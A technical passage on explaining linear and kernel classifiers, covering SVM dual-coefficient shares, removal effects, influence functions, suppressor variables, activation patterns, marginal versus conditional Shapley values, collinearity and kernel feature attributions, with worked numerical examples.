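All of this depends on the model having a free bias. Brophy and Lowd train their support vector machine without the constraint that the coefficients sum to zero, as is normal for a model with no separate bias. Moving the origin and retraining such a model would generally change its predictions as well as the shares.

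### When the dual coefficients are not unique

The maximum-margin hyperplane is always unique, but the coefficients that express it as a sum over training examples may not be. Burges and Crisp, in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, trace this to the matrix of inner products between the examples. When there are more examples than dimensions, some rows of the matrix are linear combinations of others, and many sets of coefficients can then be equally good solutions.

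Two more points are enough to produce this in the running example. Add c = (2, 3) with label +1 and d = (0, 3) with label −1. The classifier stays the same and all four points lie on the margin. The equations for w and b₀ now hold whenever

α_a = α_b = 0.5 − t and α_c = α_d = t,

for any t between 0 and 0.5. With the original origin and x = (3, 2), the shares of a, b, c and d are (4, −1, 0, 0) when t = 0 and (0, 0, 6, −3) when t = 0.5. One solution gives a and b all of the score apart from the bias, and the other gives them none of it. Which one a person sees depends on the software that solved the problem, perhaps even on the order of the training data. The feature contributions are (3, 0) in every case.

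The coefficients are unique if the vectors (1, xᵢ) for the points on the margin are linearly independent, which is impossible when more than d + 1 points in d dimensions lie on the margin. With a Gaussian kernel and no duplicate examples, the mapped points are always linearly independent, so the coefficients are unique. Penalising the squares of the margin violations in the soft-margin version also makes the multipliers unique, and by symmetry it gives all four points in the example multipliers of the same size.

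Losses with a derivative everywhere, such as the logistic loss, have a natural choice of coefficients. Hammoudeh and Lowd derive it by setting the gradient of the training objective to zero. If the objective is the average of a loss ℓ over n examples plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the coefficient of example i is −ℓ′ᵢ/(λn), where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss at that example's score. This coefficient is large for examples that the model fits badly. The fitted model determines it, although other coefficients may produce the same w.

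Burges and Crisp also describe the reverse case, where the coefficients are unique but the classifier isn't. They train a soft-margin machine on the points +1 and −1, which matches the running example after the move to (1, 1). With a penalty of C = 0.25 per unit of violation, both multipliers equal 0.25 and the first weight is 0.5, but any bias from −0.5 to 0.5 is optimal. The two example shares for x are therefore 0.5 each, while its score can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. They regard such cases as exceptions, which occur only when the margin region can slide sideways without changing the objective.

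### Shares and removal effects

An example's share is the amount by which the score would fall without that example if all the other coefficients stayed the same. Retraining the model on the remaining data would change those coefficients, so the actual drop can differ from the share.

In the running example, training on a alone gives w = 0 and allows any bias of at least 1. With the smallest such bias, every input scores 1. Training on b alone likewise gives w = 0 and a score of −1 for every input. So removing b lowers the score of x from 2 to 1, and removing a lowers it to −1. The removal effects, meaning the score with the example minus the score without it, are 3 for a and 1 for b. The shares of a and b were 4 and −1 with the original origin, and 1 and 1 with the origin at the mean. The removal effects don't depend on the origin, but they add up to 4, which is neither the score nor its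 difference from either baseline.

In the more extreme four-point version, with t = 0.25, all four examples have nonzero shares, but deleting any one of them leaves the classifier unchanged because the other three still determine the same margin. An example with a multiplier of zero, however, has no share, and removing it never changes the classifier. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, reserves the term "support vector" for points on the margin whose removal would change the solution, while Burges and Crisp use it for any point with a positive multiplier. The four-point data set has no support vectors by the first definition and four by the second.

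According to *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, adding a single suitable data point can always reduce a soft-margin machine's weight vector to w = 0, so that it assigns every input to the same class. Every feature contribution is then zero and the training examples' shares sum to zero, even though removing the added point would restore a working classifier.

Ridge regression, which fits numerical targets by minimising Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + κ‖w‖², allows an exact comparison. Leave out the bias, and write eᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ for the error on example i and A for the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + κI. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = Σ(eᵢ/κ)xᵢ, so the dual coefficient is eᵢ/κ. If we delete example i and keep κ fixed, a standard matrix identity gives the new weights without any retraining. The results for an input x are:

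- Share: eᵢ(xᵢ·x)/κ
- Removal effect: eᵢ(xᵢᵀA⁻¹x)/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ
- Influence function: eᵢ(xᵢᵀA⁻¹x)

The influence function, which comes from robust statistics, approximates the removal effect by calculating the rate at which the solution changes as an example gains weight in the training objective, then extrapolating to a weight of zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe how it works for any smooth, strictly convex training problem. They measure the effect on the loss for a test input, but the same argument works for its score. The calculation involves the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which for ridge regression is proportional to A⁻¹. Because the extrapolation is linear, it misses the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). The leverage hᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so for ridge regression the influence function's estimate is never larger in magnitude than the removal effect. The error is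 small when no example has much leverage, as is typical of large data sets with few features.

All three quantities contain the error eᵢ but compare the example with the input differently. The share uses the plain inner product, while the other two use A⁻¹, which depends on all the training examples and so accounts for what the rest of the data already provides. If κ is very large, A is nearly κI and the three agree.

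For a numerical case, take the running example with the origin at (1, 1), so that a = (1, 0) has target 1, b = (−1, 0) has target −1 and x = (2, 1). The first weight is 2/(2 + κ), and it becomes 1/(1 + κ) if we delete either example. By symmetry, a and b always get the same values:

| | κ = 2 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Share of each example | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Removal effect of each example | 0.33 | 0.09 |
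| Influence function for each example | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With the weak penalty, each example's share is half of the score, but deleting one changes the score by less than 5 percent because training on the other alone gives nearly the same weight. Shares split the credit between redundant examples, while removal effects give almost none to either. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the effect of a group of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

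The two measures can also disagree in sign. With the original origin and κ = 1, the input (3, 1) has a score of 1.27. The share of b is −0.64, because the input resembles b in the second feature and b has a negative target. But deleting b lowers the score by 0.11. Including b reduces the second weight from 0.17 to −0.36, which lowers the score, and increases the first weight from 0.33 to 0.55, which raises the score slightly more. The share of b doesn't include the effect of the first weight's increase, because that increase comes from a change in a's coefficient.

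Shapley values are a compromise between shares and removal effects. They add up to the score, as shares do, but use retrained models, as removal effects do. The players are the training examples, and v(S) is the score after training on S alone, or zero if S is empty. In the case just described, the Shapley values are 1.47 for a and −0.20 for b. Their drawback is the number of training runs, which Hammoudeh and Lowd put at about 2ⁿ for exact values, compared with n + 1 for leave-one-out analysis, which deletes each example in turn.

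Shares take much less computation, since they need only the trained model, and can still help find examples whose removal matters. TREX approximates an ensemble of decision trees with a kernel model and ranks the training examples by their coefficients and shares. Brophy and Lowd tested the rankings on four data sets by removing highly ranked examples and retraining. They found that TREX identified influential examples better than the alternatives and ran orders of magnitude faster. This supports using shares to decide which examples to inspect, but an individual share still doesn't predict what removing that example would do. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd doesn't list shares of this kind among the methods that estimate leave-one-out effects.

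They also point out that methods of this type tend to rank the examples with the largest losses first, whatever the input. This happens because the coefficient eᵢ/κ in the formula for the share is the same for every input. A badly fitted example, perhaps one with a wrong label, can therefore dominate the explanations of many unrelated decisions.

### What carries over to other kernels

The row totals can be computed for every kernel, because the dual form has one term per example. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the first section's formula with γ = 1, the similarity between a and b is e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The support vector machine for the running example then has multipliers of 1/(1 − e⁻²) ≈ 1.16 and a bias of zero. The input x has a score of 0.42, the sum of 0.43 from a and −0.01 from b.

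A Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so moving the origin of the inputs does not change these shares. However, the shares still depend on the origin in the space of mapped inputs. Moving that origin to the mean of the mapped training examples changes the kernel but not the classifier, and the shares become 0.21 each. The original kernel's values are always positive, so an example can only push the score towards its own label, but after centring, b supports the positive decision again.

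The column totals survive only if the kernel is a sum of separate functions of each feature, as the linear kernel is. The polynomial kernel (1 + x·x′)² is not. Trained on a and b, it gives both examples a multiplier of 1/16 and a bias of −1. The similarities of 81 and 9 then produce shares of 5.06 and −0.56 and a score of 3.5. Multiplying out the kernel gives the score as a function of the features:

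f(x) = x₁/4 + x₁²/4 + x₁x₂/4 − 1.

At x = (3, 2), the first two terms add up to 3 and belong to feature 1. The third term is 1.5 and involves both features. It is part of the similarity between x and a, so the training examples' shares already include it, but a table with one column per feature has no column for it. A Gaussian kernel multiplies one factor per feature, so every similarity involves every feature, and no part of the sum belongs to a single column.

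## Correlated features and what a weight says about the data

The contribution wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) describes a linear classifier exactly, whether or not the features are correlated. But when they are correlated, a model that predicts a disease can give age a large weight even if age is unrelated to the disease, and two classifiers that fit the data equally well can have very different weights. People still tend to conclude from a large weight that age is related to the disease.

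### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The standard example comes from a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and others on brain imaging. It has a signal z, which is also the label, and some noise η:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

The second feature, x₂, contains only noise, so on its own it can't predict the label better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so the weights (1, −1) recover the label perfectly.

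If z and η can each be +1 or −1, there are four possible points, and two of them are the training points of the running example:

| Point | Label z | Noise η | Score x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (2, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (0, −1) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| b = (0, 1) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Trained on only a and b, the support vector machine gave the second feature zero weight because the noise was the same in both. With all four points, the constraints for a and b still require w₁ ≥ 1, and those for (0, −1) and b require w₂ ≤ −1. The solution is therefore w = (1, −1) with a bias of 0.

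The contributions for b relative to the mean, which is now (0, 0), are (0, −1), so the entire negative score is attributed to a feature unrelated to the label. The arithmetic is right, because b has an average first feature and above-average noise, so its signal must be below average. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, an older patient with average blood pressure has a low reading for their age, and the negative prediction is attributed to age.

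A nonzero weight on a suppressor can also look like discrimination. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts this difference, so sex gets a nonzero weight. In the four-point example, the scores are +1 and −1 for both values of x₂. Removing the weight on x₂ to make the model fairer would change the scores to 2 and 0 for one group and 0 and −2 for the other, making the score depend on the attribute.

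### Activation patterns

The remedy in the 2014 paper is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, Cov(x)w, where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features. Entry j of the pattern is

Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)wₖ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)),

the covariance between feature j and the score. The weights describe how to compute the score from the features, while the pattern describes how the features vary with the score. In the four-point example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so the pattern is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The suppressor gets zero.

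Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study a noisier version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The label z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the features are az plus normally distributed noise, where a = (1, 0) is now the signal's direction. The noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, correlation c and covariance matrix C. The best classifier has weights proportional to C⁻¹a, so w₂/w₁ = −cs₁/s₂. For c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights of unit length are about (0.70, −0.71), so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Using the suppressor raises accuracy from 87 to 97 percent.

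The label itself adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so Cov(x) = C + aaᵀ and the pattern is

(1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711, 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711) ≈ (0.91, 0).

(The paper's formula gives 0.20 for the first entry because it uses C instead of Cov(x). The second entry is zero either way.)

For the best linear classifier in this model, w = C⁻¹a, so the pattern is (C + aaᵀ)C⁻¹a = (1 + aᵀC⁻¹a)a, which is a multiple of a. The pattern is therefore proportional to the difference between the two class means, which is why a feature with the same mean in both classes gets a zero. This also limits what we can learn from the pattern, because we could compute that difference from the labelled data without a classifier.

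For other classifiers, the pattern can be nonzero for a feature that has zero weight and no association with the label. If we keep the original weights (1, 0) for the four points, the pattern is (2, 1). The second entry is nonzero because the score still contains the noise, which is correlated with x₂. A pattern measures association with the score, and it can be used to measure association with the label only when the classifier has removed the noise.

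### Which methods credit a suppressor

For the same two-feature model, Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of popular methods give the suppressor:

| Method | What it measures | Credit to the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or gradient | Change in score per unit of the feature | Yes |
| Marginal Shapley values | wⱼ times the distance from the mean | Yes |
| Conditional Shapley values | Average change in the expected score as features become known | Yes |
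| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between baseline and input, times the distance | Yes |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted near the input | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature | Yes |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error after removing the feature | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average score if every input had a given value of the feature | Yes |
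| M-plot | Average score among inputs that do have that value | No |
| FIRM | Spread of the averages in the M-plot | No |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of feature and score | No |

The M-plot and FIRM give zero for x₂ because the average score is 0 whatever the value of x₂. Most of the other methods change x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, which changes the score. The gradient of a linear score is wⱼ everywhere, so the integrated gradients attribution is wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), the same formula as before. (The paper prints a version with squared features, which doesn't follow from the definition, but its conclusion about the suppressor still holds.) Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Bach and colleagues, can give x₂ a zero or nonzero attribution, depending on the reference point.

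Conditional Shapley values give the suppressor, x₂, a smaller attribution in magnitude than marginal ones do. At the input (2, 1), the score is 0.69. The marginal values are 1.41 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, while the conditional values are 0.82 and −0.13. Learning x₂ first leaves the expected score at 0, but learning it after x₁ lowers the expected score from 0.95 to 0.69. The conditional value for x₂ is the average of these two changes, 0 and −0.26.

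Retraining a linear model on each subset of features still gives credit to the suppressor x₂. R², the share of the label's variance that the model explains, is 0.56 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone, and 0.78 with both, so the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.11. Any method that measures what a feature adds to the others will give credit to a suppressor, because a suppressor improves predictions only when combined with other features.

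### Association as a requirement

Haufe and colleagues think that crediting suppressors defeats the purpose of most explanations. They propose that attribution methods should have the statistical association property, which means that a method gives a feature a nonzero attribution only if the feature by itself is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people already assume this property when they check a model against expert knowledge, look for new scientific hypotheses or decide what to change in the world. They regard it as necessary for these purposes but not sufficient.

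Exclusive-or is a hard test for this requirement. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the label be their product. Either feature alone leaves the label at 50:50, but together they determine it, so under the association property neither can receive credit. Now take the classifier f(x) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). The score is 1 and the average score is 0, so completeness requires the contributions to add up to 1, and no method can satisfy both requirements. One of the uses that Haufe and colleagues list is finding combinations of unknown genetic factors behind a disease, and a researcher doing that would want to know about both features.

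Counting a feature as important if it is associated with the label once some of the other features are known would include the features in exclusive-or, but it would also include suppressors. For example, among the four points above, the label always has the opposite sign to x₂ when x₁ = 0. Single-feature association excludes both kinds of feature, so neither test distinguishes them. Doing so seems to require some knowledge of how the data arose, which Haufe and colleagues also say explanations need.

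The property is reasonable to require when someone wants to know whether a feature is itself a marker of the disease, but it is too strict as a general condition on explanations.

### Tests with known answers

Wilming and colleagues also built a benchmark whose 64 features are the pixels of an 8 × 8 image. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left of the image, and a distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covers the whole image. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. For each data set, they trained linear classifiers on 800 images and kept 200 for validation. The classifiers were almost perfect at the strongest signal.

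They then checked how well each method ranked the signal pixels above the rest. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random signal pixel ranks above a random other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. At the strongest signal, activation patterns and FIRM came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, and SHAP, which they ran with the option that accounts for correlations, was in between. Permutation importance gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contains only the signal.

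The benchmark counts a feature as important only if it is associated with the class, so it favours methods that measure association. The classifiers did use the upper right corner, to subtract the distractor. A method with a low score locates the signal poorly but may still describe the classifier correctly.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to nonlinear classifiers with a method called PatternLocal. It has three steps:

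1. Fit a linear approximation to the classifier around the input, for example with LIME, and call its weights w and its output ỹ.
2. Weight the training examples by how close they are to the input.
3. Give feature j the value Cov(xⱼ, ỹ)/(Var(ỹ) + λ), using the weighted examples, where λ ≥ 0 stabilises the result.

Their small example adds a suppressor to an exclusive-or problem. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The gradient gives x₃ a nonzero weight almost everywhere, while PatternLocal reduces its value nearly to zero. But PatternLocal still assigns importance to x₁ and x₂, although each alone is independent of the label. So even a method designed to remove suppressors has to violate the association property when the label depends on an interaction.

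The proof that x₃ gets exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole data set, so it holds only when the weighting in step 2 is very broad. In the linear suppressor example, suppose the features are normally distributed with the covariances of the four points, and w = (1, −1). With equal weights on all examples and λ = 0, PatternLocal gives (1, 0). If an example at distance r from the input instead has weight exp(−r²/2), the result is (0.67, −0.33). The suppressor's attribution keeps growing in size as the weighting narrows, and the result approaches (0.5, −0.5), which is proportional to w.

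The main test used 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels with block shapes in noise, and classifiers with at least 90 percent accuracy. The class depended on which shape appeared, on an exclusive-or of the signs of two shapes, or on a shape that could move and rotate. PatternLocal's maps were clearly closer to the true shapes than those of other attribution methods in the last two settings. With moving shapes and correlated noise, however, the Sobel and Laplace filters, which detect edges without using the classifier, did as well or better. A good result on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method explains the classifier. In a second test, on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, the filters failed on the examples shown because the lesions lacked clear edges. PatternLocal also needs aligned images and enough training data near each input.

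### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Correlation is also what separates the two main versions of Shapley values. Take a linear score with no bias and two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal values are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, whatever ρ is. For the conditional values, we need the expected score when only some features are known. Knowing x₁ makes the expected value of x₂ equal to ρx₁, and vice versa, so

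- v({1}) = w₁x₁ + ρw₂x₁
- v({2}) = w₂x₂ + ρw₁x₂
- v({1, 2}) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Averaging feature 1's effect over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½v({1}) + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = w₁x₁ + ½ρ(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂),

and φ₂ is the same with the indices swapped. For w = (1, 0), ρ = 0.8 and x = (1, 1), the conditional values are 0.6 and 0.4. The second feature receives 0.4 although the classifier never uses it.

The conditional values therefore depend on which features the analyst includes. If the analyst included only feature 1, its value would be 1 instead of 0.6. Chen and colleagues saw this in a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a survey of 25,535 people. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the conditional calculation, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell. They suggest that this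 could help detect a model that relies on a sensitive attribute through its correlates.

The original SHAP paper proposed the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right definition and that trying to improve the approximation is a mistake. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers someone enters into the algorithm. Changing one of those numbers doesn't change the others, so an absent feature should follow its marginal distribution, without conditioning on the features that are present. This argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the world, because it involves only the causal relation between the algorithm's inputs and its output.

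In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) shows that with two features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of two sets of causal Shapley values, one that assumes x₁ influences x₂ and one that assumes the reverse. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version turns correlation into causation and is fundamentally flawed. That follows if a reader takes the values as effects, but not if they take them as information, since knowing x₂ does give us information about the score.

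Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that the marginal version runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Rozenfeld, who defends the marginal version, gives a child under 16 with a driving licence as an example of such an input. Frye and colleagues tested the consequences on synthetic data with 20 features, defining outliers as points whose first five features broke the usual correlations. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the largest values. Marginal values gave wrong explanations for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values did so far less often.

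Those explanations were for isolation forests, a tree-based method, and the objection is much weaker for a linear score. A linear formula can't behave erratically on strange inputs, and averaging it over people with impossible combinations of features gives the same result as evaluating it at the mean.

Frye and colleagues' other objection, that a developer can hide a model's dependence on a feature, applies fully to linear models. They trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its use of sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people. Its overall marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

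Chen and colleagues used their loan and gene experiments to argue that the right version depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same distinction and compares both versions using linear models on four prediction tasks from US census data. A third option is to model the causal relations between features, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does to separate direct from indirect effects. In the suppressor example, if x₂ drives the noise in x₁, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the score by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through x₁, so the total effect is zero.

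Chen and colleagues' position seems right for linear classifiers, but conditional values measure what a feature adds to prediction, not whether it is associated with the label. A suppressor adds a good deal to prediction. Frye and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model of the label's probability, the conditional value function is the probability of the label given the known features. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of ten features, and found that the gain in accuracy from each feature agreed with its conditional value. Conditional values are also harder to compute. In the running example, no training point shares a feature value with x = (3, 2), so the analyst must assume a distribution or estimate one from nearby examples, for instance with a kernel.

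### Collinear features

Features are collinear when one of them is a linear function of the others, or nearly so. Suppose that b had been (0, 0) instead of (0, 1) in the two-point example. Then x₁ = 2x₂ at both points, and any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, together with a bias of −1, give a and b scores of +1 and −1. Three of these choices are:

| Weights | Contributions for a, relative to the mean | Score of (3, 2) |
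|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 3 |

The support vector machine gives the first, because it has the smallest sum of squares, and the ℓ1 penalty |w₁| + |w₂| gives the second. A developer could switch to the third and claim that the model ignores feature 1, without changing the score of any input on the line x₁ = 2x₂. The conditional Shapley values for a are (0.5, 0.5) under all three, because either feature determines the other. This makes the values hard to manipulate, but they also can't be used to distinguish the three classifiers, which give different outputs for (3, 2).

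Real features are rarely perfectly collinear, so the data usually determine the weights, but the estimates may be imprecise. With n examples, two standardised features with correlation ρ, and errors of variance σ², ordinary least squares gives each weight a variance of σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.99, this is about 50 times the variance with uncorrelated features. The variance of w₁ + w₂ is 2σ²/(n(1 + ρ)), which falls as ρ rises. When ρ is close to 1, the data therefore determine the combined effect of the two features much more precisely than how it is divided between them.

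Ridge regression adds the penalty κ‖w‖², which shrinks the uncertain part most. It multiplies the sum of the two weights by n(1 + ρ)/(n(1 + ρ) + κ) and their difference by n(1 − ρ)/(n(1 − ρ) + κ). For ρ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1n, these factors are 0.95 and 0.09. Least-squares weights of (3, −1) become about (1.13, 0.77), so the second feature now counts in favour instead of against. The new weights are more stable, but the nearly equal split comes from the penalty.

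Lasso, which uses the ℓ1 penalty, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. A small change in the data can alter which one it keeps, so a zero weight is poor evidence that a feature is irrelevant. The elastic net combines the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties and spreads weight over the group. In the gene experiment of Chen and colleagues, ranking genes by marginal Shapley values found more of the 40 true genes with an elastic net than with lasso. The elastic net with marginal values worked about as well as lasso with conditional values, but fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. Changing the model often takes less computation than changing the attribution method when the goal is for correlated features to share credit.

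Neither penalty reliably removes suppressors. Ridge regression with κ = 4 on the four-point example gives weights of (0.4, −0.2). The suppressor's smaller weight leaves some noise in the score, and the activation pattern becomes (0.6, 0.2) instead of (1, 0). Lasso, which minimises Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + μ(|w₁| + |w₂|), gives (0.75, −0.625) for μ = 1. The suppressor drops out only once μ reaches 8/3, and by then the classifier gives two of the four points a score of zero and can't assign them to either class.

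## Kernel classifiers: exact splits, gradients and overall relevance

A classifier with a nonlinear kernel has no single weight for each feature, so the formula wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) doesn't apply to it. How much of the division by features survives depends on the kernel. Fitting a support vector machine to the original two training points, a = (2, 1) with label +1 and b = (0, 1) with label −1, gives these score functions for features that are never negative:

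| Kernel | Score f(x) | Score of x = (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x₁ − 1 | 2 |
| Histogram intersection | min(x₁, 2) − 1 | 1 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | x₁/4 + x₁²/4 + x₁x₂/4 − 1 | 3.5 |
| Gaussian with γ = 1 | 1.157 · e^(−(x₂−1)²/2) · [e^(−(x₁−2)²/2) − e^(−x₁²/2)] | 0.42 |

All four give a score of +1 to a and −1 to b. We can divide the linear and histogram scores exactly among the features, but the other two combine features in a way that prevents this.

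### Kernels that are sums over features

Bach and colleagues call a kernel sum-decomposable if it is a sum of kernels that each look at one feature:

k(x, x′) = k₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + k_d(x_d, x′_d).

As with the linear kernel, adding up the dual form over the examples then leaves one number per feature. Their split is

φⱼ = b₀/d + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢkⱼ(xᵢⱼ, xⱼ),

which adds up to the score exactly.

The histogram intersection kernel, Σⱼ min(xⱼ, x′ⱼ), measures how much two histograms overlap. It was popular in image classification, where each feature counted how often some typical small patch occurred in the picture. In the running example, the overlap of a with itself is 3, that of b with itself is 1, and that of a with b is also 1. The multipliers are both 1 and the bias is −1. For x = (3, 2), the sums are:

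- Feature 1: min(2, 3) − min(0, 3) = 2
- Feature 2: min(1, 2) − min(1, 2) = 0

Adding the bias gives the score of 1. The formula spreads the bias over the features, which changes their contributions to (1.5, −0.5), so it is again better to list the bias separately.

The first feature contributes 2 to the score of x and 2 to the score of a, although its value is 3 in one and 2 in the other. No training point has a value above 2 for this feature, so raising the value past 2 adds no overlap, whereas a linear contribution would keep growing.

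As with linear scores, contributions can be measured relative to a baseline r. If Fⱼ(xⱼ) is the sum over examples for feature j, the feature's contribution is Fⱼ(xⱼ) − Fⱼ(rⱼ), which for the baseline (1, 1) gives (1, 0). By the same argument as for linear scores, this is the only formula that satisfies completeness and makes each contribution depend only on that feature's value and equal zero at the baseline. One curve per feature therefore describes the entire classifier.

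### Polynomial kernels and interactions

Multiplying out the kernel (1 + x·x′)² and collecting terms gives the score

f(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ (Aⱼxⱼ + Bⱼxⱼ²) + Σ_{j<k} Cⱼₖxⱼxₖ,

where Aⱼ = 2Σᵢβᵢxᵢⱼ, Bⱼ = Σᵢβᵢxᵢⱼ² and Cⱼₖ = 2Σᵢβᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖ. (The kernel's constant term drops out because the dual coefficients βᵢ add up to zero.) The terms with Aⱼ and Bⱼ belong to feature j. The terms with Cⱼₖ are what statisticians call interactions. With 100 features there are 4,950 of them.

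An interaction has no natural owner, and even its size depends on the baseline. For x = (3, 2), we can change one feature at a time from its baseline value and see what is left over:

| Baseline | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

The remainder is (x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂)/4. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) turns part of the interaction into an effect of the second feature alone. The attribution is complete whether we give the remainder to feature 1, give it to feature 2 or split it equally between them, as Shapley values do. But each choice makes at least one feature's contribution depend on the other feature's value. No attribution can satisfy completeness and both requirements when the score contains an interaction. With only a few features, listing the interactions as separate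 items is probably most informative.

In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) rewrite a kernel model's predictions as a weighted sum of the original features. They show that this is exact on the training data if there are at least as many features as examples and the feature matrix has full rank. Otherwise they approximate the kernel and report what proportion of it the approximation captures. They tested the method by predicting the dissolved solids (mostly sugar) in apples from the light spectrum, with 255 features and 119 training examples. The linear version had the same training error as the Gaussian kernel model and a slightly higher median error on new apples, 0.646 against 0.621.

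But exactness on the training data is a weak guarantee, because with that many features a linear formula can usually reproduce any training scores. In the running example with a free bias, all four kernels give the same scores to a and b, so the method gives each kernel weights of (1, 0), although their scores for x range from 0.42 to 3.5. The weights summarise the training scores and can miss most of what the kernel does elsewhere.

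### The gradient of a Gaussian score

For a kernel with derivatives, the obvious replacement for the weights is the gradient, which contains the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For the Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 it is

∇f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢk(xᵢ, x)(xᵢ − x).

Each training example adds a vector to the sum, pointing from x towards the example if its label is positive and away from it if its label is negative. Examples similar to x usually contribute most.

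At x = (3, 2), example a adds 1.157 × 0.368 × (−1, −1), or about (−0.43, −0.43). Example b is so far away that it adds only (0.02, 0.01), so the gradient is about (−0.40, −0.42). Both entries are negative, so raising either feature would lower the score. Yet x is on the positive side because its first feature is large.

This happens because the score peaks near (2.2, 1), just past a, and x lies beyond the peak in both features. Increasing either feature moves x further from a, the only positive example. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes at x, but it explains little about why the score is positive.

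Bach and colleagues raise this objection to gradients in general. They point out that the gradient at x has no direct relationship to the score at x and may lead to a local optimum with the same sign instead of to the decision boundary. Both points apply here. Following the gradient uphill from x leads to the peak, while following it downhill leads away from both training points, and the score approaches zero but never becomes negative.

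### The Taylor split

Their alternative is to take the gradient at a point r on the decision boundary and multiply it by the distance from there to x:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ(r), with f(r) = 0.

This is the first-order Taylor approximation of the score around r, which is why they prefer a boundary point close to x.

In the running example, the boundary is the line x₁ = 1, where every point is equally similar to a and b. The point on it nearest to x is (1, 2), where the gradient is (0.85, 0). Multiplying the gradient's components by the distances to x along each feature, 2 and 0, gives contributions of about 1.70 and 0. Their sum is about four times the score of 0.42.

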